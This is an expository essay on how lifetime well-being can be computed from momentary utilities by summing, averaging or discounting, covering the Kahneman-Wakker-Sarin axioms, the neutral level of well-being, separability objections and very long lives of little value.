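# Adding up a life: summing, averaging and discounting momentary utilities over a whole trajectory

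## Momentary utility, trajectories and three ways to total them

A trajectory is a sequence of states over time, such as a person's life or the run of a computer program that acts in steps. The state at each time t has a value, called its momentary utility (u_t), and the trajectory as a whole has a lifetime value. For persons, these are also called momentary well-being and lifetime well-being. The three simplest rules for calculating lifetime value from momentary utilities are the sum, the average and the discounted sum, which gives later moments less weight.

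Adding up moments is an old idea. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, "utility" meant pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe how economists gradually came to use the word instead for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Summing remained common after this change. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, points out that economists usually model a person's preferences over lifetime consumption as a sum of utilities per period, often a discounted one, and that public health researchers add up the quality of a person's health in each period to get quality-adjusted life years. Adler's own, modest argument for the summed form is that single periods are easier to judge than whole lives.

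### What the momentary numbers measure

On Bentham's reading, u_t measures how pleasant or unpleasant the moment is. Kahneman and colleagues call this "instant utility" and argue that researchers can measure it from people's reports during the experience or from physiological signs. In one experiment they describe, people moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching short film clips. This produced a curve of momentary values, which is the input the formulas use.

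Other theories of well-being supply such a curve less readily. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* sets out what a theory must hold if a life's value is to be built up from the values of its moments. Nothing outside a moment may affect how good that moment is, and the value of the whole must follow from the values of the moments, whatever their order. This view is called atomism. Hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person, fits it well. For the hedonist Fred Feldman, the smallest units of value are facts such as Jones being happy to degree +12 at noon on a certain day.

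Desire satisfaction is harder to assign to a moment. If someone wants something today and it comes about in ten years, the value could be credited to either date, but in both cases it depends on something outside that moment. Raibley therefore allows desire theories only a weaker form of atomism. Achievements are harder still, because some philosophers hold that their value belongs to a stretch of life rather than to any single moment in it. All three rules start from a list of dated values, so anyone who thinks that part of the good in a life has no date must either assign it one or leave it out of the total.

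The same formulas apply in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. There, u_t is the reward, a number the program receives at each step. The designer usually chooses how to compute it, and it need not measure anything that is good for anyone.

### The three formulas and two lives

Take a trajectory of n steps with momentary utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

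- Sum: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Discounted sum: u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the second step counts for 90% of its momentary utility, the third for 81%, and so on.

Suppose life A has three years at a utility of 8 and life B has six years at a utility of 5. (The lives are short to keep the arithmetic simple, but decades would work as well as years.) Life B is better by sum, 30 to 24, but life A is better by average, 8 to 5.

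Under the discounted sum, the answer depends on γ. A is ahead by 3 in each of the first three years, a lead worth 3(1 + γ + γ²) in total. B then has three more years at 5, worth 5γ³(1 + γ + γ²). Both totals share the factor 1 + γ + γ², so A wins when 5γ³ is less than 3, which means γ is below about 0.843, and B wins when γ is above that threshold. The table shows one value of γ on each side of the threshold, and its last three columns repeat the comparison after subtracting 3 from every momentary utility.

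| Rule | A | B | Better | A, less 3 a year | B, less 3 a year | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 30 | B | 15 | 12 | A |
| Average | 8 | 5 | A | 5 | 2 | A |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 19.5 | 18.4 | A | 12.2 | 7.4 | A |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 21.7 | 23.4 | B | 13.6 | 9.4 | A |

The rules also treat order differently. Three years at 8 followed by three at 2 have the same sum and average as those six years in reverse, but for any γ below 1, the discounted sum is higher when the better years come first.

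### What each rule needs from measurement

Subtracting 3 from every utility may only change the units, like converting a temperature from kelvins to Celsius. That depends on how much information the numbers carry.

An ordinal scale records only which moments are better than which, so adding its numbers is useless. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) illustrates this with the Mohs scale of hardness. Diamond's number equals topaz's plus gypsum's, but diamond's hardness is in no sense the sum of the other two. An interval scale, like Celsius, also records how large the differences are, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, like grams, has a zero that means none of the thing measured.

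Averages need only an interval scale, provided it is the same scale at every time. Nebel defines the average as the level from which all the differences add up to zero, which does not depend on where the scale puts its zero. Adding 3 to every number raises every life's average by 3. Sums need more than an interval scale. Adding the temperatures of two bodies at 2 °C gives 4, which is the sum of their distances from the freezing point of water, not a combined temperature. Nebel is writing about adding well-being across people, but the same point applies to adding it across times, with the length of a life in place of the size of a population.

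The ranking changes because the lives differ in length. If two lives are equally long, shifting the scale takes the same amount from each total and preserves the ranking. But life A lasts three years and life B lasts six, so subtracting 3 from each year takes 9 from A and 18 from B, and B's lead of 6 becomes a deficit of 3. The discounted sum has the same weakness, because the discount weights add up to more over a longer life, so the shift subtracts more from it. After the shift, A has the higher discounted sum at every γ below 1.

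Adler shows how an interval scale can still work. Every life gets the same number of periods, say six, and "dead" is one of the states a period can be in, with its own number. If "dead" gets 0, then A scores 24 and B 30, as before. Subtracting 3 from every number, including the one for "dead", gives A 15 − 9 = 6 and B 12, so B still leads by 6. The method still requires a decision about zero, but it is now a decision about how the number for "dead" compares with the numbers for living. Adler makes it by asking for a threshold, a level at which one more period of life is exactly as good as none.

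### The neutral level and the dispute over it

The threshold is the neutral level, the momentary utility at which a moment is neither good nor bad, and it is set at zero. If the neutral level is N on the original scale, the sums for lives A and B are 3(8 − N) and 6(5 − N), which are equal when N is 2. B is the better life if N is below 2, and A is better if N is above 2. If N is above 5, every year of B is a loss, and B would have been better shorter.

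Hedonists have the most direct way of fixing the neutral level. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure with felt temperature, where "neither hot nor cold" is a distinctive experience that people recognise in different settings, and they propose "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" as the natural zero. This works if pleasure is what matters and the feeling is constant across settings. It is less helpful for moments that mix pleasure and pain. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, discusses the view that a unit of pain is twice as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. On that view, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth −4 even though it holds more pleasure than pain, so equal quantities of the two do not mark the neutral point.

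In *A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*, the philosopher John Broome defines the neutral level as the one at which extending a person's life is exactly as good for the person as not extending it. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), he takes the benefit of living on to be the difference in overall goodness between the longer life and the shorter one. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Weighing Lives*, Broome treats lifetime well-being as the sum of momentary well-being, with zero set at the neutral level. He has to reject a view that he thinks may be Epicurus's, on which extending a life is normally neutral at any level, because every level would then count as zero and the definition would not single one out.

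Broome's definition suits the sum much better than the average. Adding a year at 7 lowers life A's average from 8 to 7.75 but raises life B's from 5 to about 5.3. If lives are ranked by their average, the "neutral" level for continuing is therefore 8 in life A and 5 in life B. Brown makes the general point that an averaging theory cannot identify neutrality by whether a life gets better as it gets longer. Someone who averages can still call a life good or bad, but needs another way to decide where zero is.

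One such way is to compare a life with never existing, so that a good life is one that is better for the person than no life at all. Broome denies that this comparison makes sense. Bykvist (2007) agrees, because a person who does not exist is not well off to any degree, "not even to a zero degree". Brown also agrees and adds that the definition merges two questions that should stay separate. A person may have a wretched life without having been harmed by being brought into existence, if she would otherwise never have existed and so could not have been better off.

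Another way is to imagine an empty life, say one spent entirely in a coma, and call that zero. But people disagree about how good or bad an empty life is. Some think a life without any pleasure is bad even if it contains no pain. Others, including Thomas Nagel, think that being alive and having experiences is good in itself, apart from what the experiences contain, which would put the neutral level below an empty year.

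Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against Nagel's side with a dilemma. If life itself adds a fixed amount of value each year, then an utterly empty life that goes on long enough is better than an excellent life of normal length. If life instead adds one fixed amount however long it lasts, that amount must be large to make up for decades of a mildly bad life, and then a life consisting of a single minute of horrendous suffering can be worth living. The argument is strong against these two versions. Anyone who sums already faces a result similar to the first, in which a huge number of barely pleasant years outweighs a splendid life. But Lee has a fair answer to that, which is that nearly everyone agrees pleasure is good, while whether bare life is good is what is in dispute.

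Economists who evaluate policies need a neutral point before the dispute is settled, so some have used surveys to estimate it. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collect eight survey estimates on a scale from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 with a mean of 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording. In one British pilot study, respondents asked where life stops being worth living gave an average of 1.26, while those asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. If lives A and B were scored on this scale, a neutral point of 1.26 would give B the higher sum, 22.4 to A's 20.2. A neutral point of 5.30 would give A a total of 8.1 and B a total of −1.8, which is worse than nothing.

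The choice of neutral point matters as much in practice. Dupret and Plant take a person whose life an intervention extends by 30 years at 7 out of 10. With the neutral point at 5, the gain is 60 points of well-being over those years, and with the neutral point at 2 it is 150, "even though no fact of the matter has changed". The survey samples were mostly small, but larger ones would not settle much, because the questions differed between surveys. More fundamentally, Nebel objects that calling some level zero does not make it the level at which there is zero well-being, just as calling the freezing point of water zero does not make it the absence of heat. Brown reviews the definitions of the neutral level and finds none that fits every theory of well-being. It therefore seems right to expect a theory of well-being to supply the neutral level, and to be wary of any total across lives of different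 lengths that is given without naming the theory it relies on. Nebel prefers to ask what operation on lives addition could stand for, such as concatenation, the joining of one stretch to the end of another, and the axioms for summing follow this approach.

### Three questions with the same formulas

Suppose someone applies the discounted sum with γ at 0.8 and reports that A beats B. They could mean that A was the better life for the person who lived it, that a person choosing at the outset would be rational to prefer A, or that a program built to maximise this quantity should pursue A. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

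What a person prefers can differ from what is good for him, as an example from Kahneman and colleagues shows. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock each time he uses it. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. His choices accurately reflect his preferences at the time but give no indication of how well his mornings go.

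Adler makes a similar distinction about discounting. He imagines Fred, who prefers whole lives in which the better periods come early, and Hilda, who values all periods of her life equally but gives extra weight to the present when she makes a decision. If they can have a better period now and a worse one later, or the reverse, both choose the better period now. Fred's choice reflects a discount factor in his view of what makes his life go well, while Hilda's reflects a pull towards the present. An observer would be wrong to infer from her choice that she thinks later years are worth less. This distinction doesn't settle whether either of them is rational.

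A designer judges an artificial agent's objective by the behaviour it leads to, and may set γ below 1 because the task could end at any step, without thinking that later steps matter less if they come. Discount rates in policy work can serve the same purpose. Dupret and Plant's formula for the value of extending a life includes one, which they say is meant to capture uncertainty about the future. A year that may never arrive gets less weight, though it would be worth as much as any other to the person who lived it.

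## Summing the moments

Bentham listed intensity and duration first among the things that make one pleasure greater than another. If the intensity is constant, the total is intensity times duration, so three hours at 8 come to 24. If it varies, the natural extension is the area under the curve of intensity over time. The economist Francis Edgeworth described this measure in 1881, in a passage that Kahneman and colleagues quote. He imagined a "psychophysical machine" that traces the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the traced curve and the zero line. For a trajectory that moves in steps, this area is the sum of the momentary utilities.

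Other features of the curve, such as its average height, its highest point or its direction at the end, might determine how good the period was. Edgeworth's machine would record all of these equally well. Kahneman and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which the area is the right measure.

### Four axioms for the area under the curve

The theory starts from utility profiles, which record a person's momentary utility over an episode, such as a twenty-minute medical procedure. Concatenating a 20-minute profile with a 30-minute one gives a 50-minute profile. The episodes need not have been consecutive. If a patient has two colonoscopies on separate days, joining the two profiles represents the patient's total experience of colonoscopy, without the days in between.

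Kahneman and colleagues call this using stopwatch time instead of calendar time, because the clock restarts at zero for each profile. An hour at a given level therefore counts the same whenever in history it happens. They build this assumption into the definition of a profile, before stating any axiom.

They then place four conditions on "total utility", the value of a whole profile:

- **Axiom 1.** Joining a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
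- **Axiom 2.** Raising momentary utility never lowers total utility.
- **Axiom 3.** Replacing one stretch of a profile with a stretch of higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.
- **Axiom 4.** If two profiles each have their momentary utility raised by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking does not change.

Axiom 3, the separability of times, requires that if one afternoon is better than another, it remains better whatever morning comes before it and whatever evening follows.

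Theorem 1 adds a technical condition to the first three axioms: very small changes in utility cannot overturn a strict ranking. Together, these conditions hold if and only if profiles are ranked by the integral of v(u_t) over time, where v is a function that assigns 0 to the neutral level and never decreases as u_t rises. When time is divided into discrete steps, the integral becomes the sum v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ).

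The choice of v can change which life is better. In the earlier comparison, life A had three years at 8 and life B had six years at 5. Their totals are now 3v(8) and 6v(5), so A is better whenever v(8) is more than twice v(5). If v leaves the numbers as they are, B is better, by 30 to 24. If v squares positive numbers, A is better, by 192 to 150. Theorem 1 is compatible with both results, but it requires the same v at every time and in every life.

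We can find v by trading intensity against duration. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, imagines an observer who judges that one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3. Then v(−5) must be twice v(−3). The original readings therefore need only rank moments and identify the neutral point, because judgements about duration determine the ratios between values of v. By the same reasoning, a day with one hour of pleasure and ten hours of pain can be good overall only if the pleasure, on the v scale, is on average more than ten times as intense as the pain.

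Theorem 2 removes v. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if profiles are ranked by the integral of momentary utility itself, which is Edgeworth's area. This requires a stronger measure of momentary utility, because Axiom 4 makes sense only if differences in that utility are meaningful.

It follows that total utility depends only on how long the person spends at each level, so the order of the moments makes no difference. It also follows that adding a stretch wholly above neutral never lowers the total, and adding one wholly below neutral never raises it. This second point seems hard to deny, but people violated it in the same paper's experiments when they judged past episodes.

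### What each axiom contributes

The corollary about added good and bad stretches needs only Axioms 1 and 2. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value, and raising that stretch above neutral cannot make the episode worse. But these two axioms are much too weak to imply that an episode's value is the sum of its moments. For example, if no moment ever falls below neutral, scoring each episode by its best moment satisfies both axioms, even though it gives a minute at 8 the same score as a decade at 8. Neutral stretches leave the best moment unchanged, and raising some moments cannot lower it.

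Separability excludes the best-moment rule. Under that rule, an afternoon that peaks at 6 beats one that peaks at 5. But if the same morning, with a peak of 9, comes before each afternoon, the two days tie at 9, so the better afternoon no longer makes a better day.

The proof of Theorem 1 shows why the ranking of profiles takes the form of a sum. Kahneman and colleagues first add neutral time to every profile until all have the same length, which Axiom 1 permits. They divide that length into at least three equal intervals and consider profiles that stay at one level within each interval. Axiom 3 implies that when two profiles share an opening or an ending, the shared part doesn't affect which is better. A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that profiles rank by V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the level in interval i.

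So far each interval has its own function, and the first hour could therefore count for more than the last. Axiom 1 rules this out, because it makes an hour at level x exactly as good alone as with neutral hours before or after it. The hour must then be worth the same in every position, and all the intervals share one function. Axiom 2 ensures that this function never decreases. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the sum becomes an integral.

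Axiom 1 excludes both of the sum's main rivals, averaging and discounting. If a neutral year is added before life A, its sum stays at 24, but its average falls from 8 to 6 and its discounted sum at γ = 0.9 falls from 21.7 to 19.5. A discounted sum is still a sum, so discounting is compatible with separability as long as the stretches being compared are equally long. The equal weights come from Axiom 1, applied to profiles without dates.

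Theorem 2 does not list separability among its conditions because Axiom 4 already contains it. Suppose one profile is at least as good as another. Adding a neutral stretch of the same length to the start of each does not change the ranking. By Axiom 4, raising or lowering both added stretches by the same amount does not change it either. Repeating this step with opening stretches at different levels gives separability for any profile made of constant stretches, which is all the proof requires.

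Axiom 4 also requires v to be a straight line. If two identical profiles have level x in the first half and are neutral in the second, adding ε to the second half of one and the first half of the other must leave them equally good. So v(x) + v(ε) = v(x + ε) for every x and ε, and the only non-decreasing functions that satisfy this are straight lines through zero. An extra unit of momentary utility is therefore worth the same to a person in agony as to a person in bliss. Someone who thinks that relieving agony matters more can reject Axiom 4 and keep Theorem 1, with a curved v. Both theorems depend on Axiom 3, which is why Kahneman and colleagues call it the crucial axiom.

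Even with all four axioms, the theorems determine only how profiles rank. For example, the square root of a positive total would rank good lives in the same order as the total itself. To make total utility equal to the integral, apart from a choice of unit, the appendix adds the axiom that the total utility of two joined profiles is the sum of their separate totals. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument for adding rests on the weaker condition of separability.

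In *Weighing Lives*, Broome also argues from the separability of times, but his subject is well-being in general, whereas Kahneman and colleagues deal only with how experience feels. Something very like Axiom 1 follows from Broome's definition of the neutral level, provided there is only one such level. Kahneman and colleagues instead identify neutral moments by how they feel. Their Axiom 1 is therefore a substantive claim that time spent feeling neither good nor bad adds nothing, which anyone who thinks being alive is good in itself will deny.

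Separability is harder to defend for well-being in general. An achievement seems to owe much of its value to the years that led up to it, whether or not those years affect how the person feels on the day. Nebel cites Broome's book on several views that separability excludes. On some of them, a life's best moment or its end has special importance, and on another, the value of an extra stretch of life depends on how good the life has been on average so far.

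### Tennis, walks and football

Separability fails when it is tested on ordinary activities. Kahneman and colleagues compare a strenuous walk with reading a book in the afternoon. The walk may well be better after a morning at a computer, but the book may be better after a morning of tennis, so the value of each afternoon depends on the morning before it. Some economists have responded by giving up additive models of preference, and Kahneman and colleagues cite such work by Itzhak Gilboa and George Constantinides.

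Kahneman and colleagues respond by applying the axiom to momentary utilities rather than to activities. Suppose the walk rates 7 after the computer and 2 after tennis, while the book rates 5 either way. The 2 already reflects the tired legs. Anyone who sees the full curve of the day can compare 7 with 5, or 2 with 5, without asking what happened in the morning. Anticipation works the same way, since dread of the evening lowers the afternoon's ratings. They compare this with the approach of the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who preserved separability by describing an outcome as a combination of present and past consumption.

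Mitrouchev finds this reply unconvincing and considers separability perhaps the most problematic axiom in the theory. In his example, John plays football and drinks a beer. If he plays first, he rates the football 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the football −3, for a total of 2, because running on a full stomach is unpleasant. Mitrouchev asks how the order can be irrelevant when it makes such a difference.

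The order of events matters here because it changes the momentary utilities. The axiom would be in doubt if a 6 followed by a 7 were better or worse than a 7 followed by a 6, and John's two afternoons do not test that. Mitrouchev reports a thought experiment from Daniel Kahneman's later work that separates these two effects of order. Someone unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and suddenly dies. This is better than winning the large prize first, because a small prize is more enjoyable before a large one. But if we know only that the person had two pleasures before dying, one much greater than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev wonders what the death adds. Presumably it removes the pleasure of looking back, which would otherwise add further moments to the total.

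Mitrouchev proposes restricting separability to episodes far enough apart in time that neither affects how the other feels. A restriction like this is necessary for predicting the value of an afternoon of football and beer from separate measurements of each, but not for adding up a curve that someone has already recorded. Relying on a recorded curve does limit the theory's practical use, because people and governments can rearrange only events, and the theorems don't predict how the curve will change when they do.

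He also questions whether all times should have equal weight. A man might rate getting up for work at −2 and playing with his cat in the evening at 7, and reasonably think the evening deserves more weight because he values the cat more. But the man's reason concerns the activity, not when it happens. If playing with the cat is worth more than it feels, then feeling is the wrong measure of momentary value, and a better measure would raise the 7 without giving the evening extra weight.

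Other objections concern the curve that the axioms take as given. The theory requires a single number for each moment, and Mitrouchev doubts that one number can capture eating chocolate while sad. The theory also requires the scale to stay fixed, and Kahneman and colleagues admit that this is likely to fail when situations differ radically, as when someone compares her experiences as a baby with those as an adult. This hardly matters for two medical procedures a week apart, but it is a serious problem for adding up a whole life, which includes both infancy and adulthood.

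Kahneman later lost confidence in the programme. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. If he was right, the area under the curve measures something most people don't much care about, though the theorems on how to add it up would still hold.

### How any evaluation can become a sum

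The tennis example is no longer a counterexample to separability if we count the effects of the past as part of the present moment. But without some limit on what we can count this way, the same step would rule out every counterexample.

Let V be any rule for evaluating histories, and let hₜ be the history up to time t. Give the empty history the value 0. Now define the utility of each moment as the change in V that it brings:

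uₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁)

When these utilities are added up over a whole life, every value from V(h₁) onward except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only V(hₙ), so the sum of the moments equals the value of the life, whatever rule V is.

Even the average can be written as a sum this way. In the table, a life has two years of pleasure at 8 and a third year at 2, and V is the average pleasure so far.

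| Year | Pleasure | Average so far | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Sum | 18 | | 6 |

The last column adds up to 6, the average. This requires counting the second year as worth nothing, although it is as pleasant as the first, and the third year as bad, although it is mildly pleasant. Someone who ranks lives by their average could therefore claim to be summing "momentary value", and the arithmetic would not prove them wrong.

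Brown likens the value of a life up to a certain time to the distance a runner has covered, and the rate at which the life is gaining value to the runner's speed. A speed calculated from the recorded distance will always agree with it, so only a separate measurement, such as a speedometer reading, can be a check on the distance. Similarly, momentary values can be evidence about a life's total value only if someone can find them without first knowing the total.

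Brown's earlier paper *Two kinds of holism about values* distinguishes two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Additivism is the view that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and invariabilism is the view that a part has the same value in every context. Together they imply atomism. G. E. Moore rejected additivism because he thought a whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Jonathan Dancy instead rejects invariabilism and lets the value of a part vary with its context. Brown sides with Moore, but the philosopher Guy Fletcher replies that the advantage Brown claims for Moore's view is illusory. The redefinition in the table keeps additivism but gives up invariabilism, since a year of pleasure at 8 is worth 8 in one place and 0 in another.

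Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivism has real content only where wholes and parts are "complete", meaning that they can exist on their own. A tabletop is complete because it can exist without a table, whereas nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. A part that can exist on its own is also a whole, so the rule for valuing wholes already gives it a value.

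For lives, the test is whether V(f followed by g) equals V(f) + V(g), where f and g are two stretches, each valued as if it were an entire short life. The average fails this test. A one-year life at 8 and a two-year life at 8 both average 8, but a sum would require the two-year life to score 16. Redefining the second year's value as 0 doesn't help, because that year on its own would score 8.

The test works best for hedonists, who can say that an hour of pleasure would be equally good with nothing before it. If someone receives a prize for thirty years' work, it is less clear what it would mean to value that day apart from those years. Additivism may have no definite implications for goods of this kind.

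The reply about tennis passes the test because Kahneman and colleagues restrict what can count toward a moment's value. The morning affects the afternoon's value only by changing how the afternoon feels, and the walker can report that feeling at the time without any view about the day's value. Under Theorem 1, v can adjust the reported numbers, but it must adjust every 8 in the same way, so it cannot turn one year at 8 into 8 and the next into 0.

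Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, relax that restriction. They hold that a life's value is the sum of its moments, but they count three things towards each moment's value: what the person enjoys at the time, the present fact that the past contained certain things, and what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen. The person doesn't have to feel any of this. A Nobel Prize can raise a scientist's well-being on every later day because she can look back on the work behind it, even if she never does. In another example, someone taps one cat on the nose on Monday, two on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. If the sequence adds value under a theory of well-being, they assign the extra value to Wednesday.

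Hersch and Weltman insist that this is still atomism, since having worked hard in the past is a fact about the present. But they admit that the numbers are flexible. They answer the objection that a very long, barely good life would beat a short, excellent one by saying that the atomist can raise the values of the excellent moments until it no longer does. When another critic objects that extra pleasures would add little to a life, they reply that the atomist need only "set the numbers correctly to deliver the desired result". A sum of numbers chosen to produce a result cannot support that result.

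Hersch and Weltman's view rules out some effects of later events. They consider Albert, a physicist who dies a year before finishing his life's research, with able students ready to complete it. If an unforeseeable accident then prevents them, Hersch and Weltman accept that Albert's life is no worse for it, unless a theory allows people to have well-being after death. They also deny that an athlete's later defeat can make her earlier training bad for her, since training gets its value from what she could expect at the time. For events within a lifetime, however, a theory can deny that later events change earlier well-being without changing the total. It can assign whatever a victory adds to the athlete's life to the day she wins. The redefinition uₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁) also prevents later events from changing earlier utilities, since it uses only the history up to t, and it can reproduce any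 total.

This flexibility can still be useful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people should treat a failure of their values to add up as a sign that they have listed them wrongly. Suppose someone claims to care ultimately only about being rich and being famous, but values being both less than the sum of the two separate values. Schwarz advises revising the list, perhaps by adding that the person also cares about not being both. Additivity then helps people state what they value, but it gives them no reason to value one thing over another, because, as Schwarz notes, it is compatible with any assignment of value to complete possibilities.

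### Whether well-being has a sum

There remains Nebel's question of what operation addition could stand for. He begins with a case where addition clearly makes sense, the lengths of rods. Laying two rods end to end produces a third, and its length is the sum of theirs. For any joining operation to support addition in this way, five conditions must hold:

- **Transitivity.** If a is at least as long as b, and b at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c.
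- **Completeness.** Any two rods are comparable in length.
- **Weak associativity.** Joining a to the combination of b and c gives the same length as joining the combination of a and b to c.
- **Independence.** Adding the same rod to each of two others, at either end, never changes which is longer.
- **The Archimedean condition.** No rod is infinitely longer than another.

When all five hold, there is a scale on which the value of a joined pair is the sum of the two separate values, and only the choice of unit is arbitrary. Zero is fixed as the value of anything that makes no difference when joined to something else.

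Nebel adds that the joining operation must be natural, for a reason closely related to the redefinition of momentary value. Otherwise, given almost any numerical scale, someone could define the "combination" of two things as a third thing whose number is the sum of theirs. All five conditions would then hold even though the addition was meaningless.

A natural operation for combining the lives of separate people is hard to find. Two lives side by side make a population rather than a person, and well-being is goodness for a person. Two lives in succession would require one person to live, say, Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, which is impossible on some theories of personal identity.

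This part of Nebel's doubt mostly disappears within a single life. The first five minutes of a life and the next ten make up its first fifteen, and all of it is good or bad for the same person. Some segments cannot be joined directly, such as Joan of Arc's last moments and a piece of Jerry Garcia's childhood, so Nebel substitutes equally good segments that do fit together. He bases the approach on Kahneman and colleagues, and notes that it gives Broome's neutral level as the zero.

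For segments of a life, Nebel accepts transitivity, completeness and weak associativity, though he acknowledges that completeness is controversial. He finds independence much less plausible. Independence is a form of separability that also makes order irrelevant. Suppose someone works tirelessly to become an astronaut and then succeeds. If the years of work were replaced with equally good years spent on something else, the success that follows might be worth less. Learning from mistakes and enjoying a variety of goods raise the same difficulty, because they depend on how segments relate to one another. David Velleman denies altogether that well-being is additive over time.

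Nebel says that people who find these objections unpersuasive can happily accept the approach, though he would prefer an account of adding across people that did not depend on adding across times. He does not conclude that sums over a life are meaningless. Hedonists are in a strong position here because they can say that the astronaut's success is worth exactly what it feels like, and that the years of work matter only if they change the feeling. Anyone who thinks that relations between moments count in their own right can object that a sum over dates leaves those relations out.

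A life's value might still be a sum of something other than momentary utilities. Nebel considers adding up the basic facts that make a life good or bad for a person, some of which could span many years. A happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood might then contribute three items, namely the childhood, the adulthood and the fact that the life went downhill. This keeps addition without requiring each item to have a date. But it requires that the same amounts of value can always be found in facts that don't interact with one another, and Nebel thinks we can't reasonably be confident of that.

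The Archimedean condition worries him too, because it implies that enough barely good segments, joined together, are better than any excellent life. Kahneman and colleagues don't have to accept this, since they assume a longest conceivable duration, and a barely good life of that length may still total less than an excellent one. If there is no limit to how long a life can be, summing does have this implication.

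## Very long lives of little value

A century at a momentary utility of 100 a year totals 10,000. A life at 0.01 a year, in which every year is only just better than nothing, reaches that total after a million years and then exceeds it. In general, if an excellent life has a finite total T and a drab life gains a fixed amount e each year, the drab life overtakes it after T/e years. Making the excellent life better only delays this. A century at a million a year would be overtaken after ten billion years.

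This is the main objection to summing, because most people think that no length of drab life could be better than the excellent century.

### Oysters, muzak and potatoes

The British idealist philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described the first case of this kind in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017) describes the two lives he compared. One is human, lasts a million years and is full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. The other is "oyster-like", with very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart accepted that the second life is better if it goes on long enough, and that eventually it is a million times better. Kraut shortens the human life to about 85 or 90 years and assumes that the oyster feels no pain.

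Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, turns the comparison into a choice. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was successful and cheerful and died at 77, or the life of an oyster. The oyster's only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. Nobody wants this life, so the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes. Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys this pleasure as much the ten millionth time as the first, which rules out the reply that it would get bored. Boredom would in any case change the momentary utilities, not the rule for combining them. Crisp adds that the problem arises for any theory that measures all the goods in a life on one scale, not just for hedonism.

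Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagines choosing between two futures for himself. In the Century of Ecstasy he lives for another hundred years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity he lives for ever, with nothing bad in his life and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. He would prefer the Century and thinks it would be better for him, but summing favours the Drab Eternity because its total grows without limit. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, gives a version of the objection with finite lives. Summing implies that for any ideal life of finite length, a vastly longer life would have been better even if its moments were never more than barely worth having.

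Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, calls this the "Single Life Repugnant Conclusion", after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion about populations. Parfit's conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes from his 1984 book, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Temkin suggests that many philosophers have misdiagnosed what is wrong with adding across people. Influenced by John Rawls and Robert Nozick, they blame the separateness of people, and so they don't challenge the additive view of a single person's interests. But in the oyster's life every benefit goes to the same individual, so if adding still seems wrong there, the separateness of people can't be the whole explanation.

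### Accepting the result

McTaggart keeps the sum unchanged and accepts the conclusion that a long enough life of little value is better than a short, excellent one. Defenders of this response therefore need a reason to distrust the intuition against that conclusion.

In a related case, Broome accepts that some number of short, mild headaches would be worse than one innocent person's premature death. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) quotes his argument that even the best philosophers can't grasp tens of billions of people intuitively, so we have to rely on theory for such numbers. Intuition misleads people in other cases too. The cables that hold up suspension bridges look too thin, and many people can't believe that natural selection could turn slime into conscious creatures, though four billion years were enough. A million years of faint pleasure is presumably just as hard to imagine.

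Bramble agrees that large numbers mislead people about value, and suspects that few of us appreciate how bad the tsunami of 26 December 2004 was. But he thinks that whether to override an intuition depends on how widely and firmly people hold it, and on whether an acceptable theory can accommodate it. Broome's examples also differ from the oyster's life, whose value nobody can test the way engineers can test a cable. And many people who choose Haydn say that the oyster's lifespan makes no difference, so they don't seem to be underestimating a large number.

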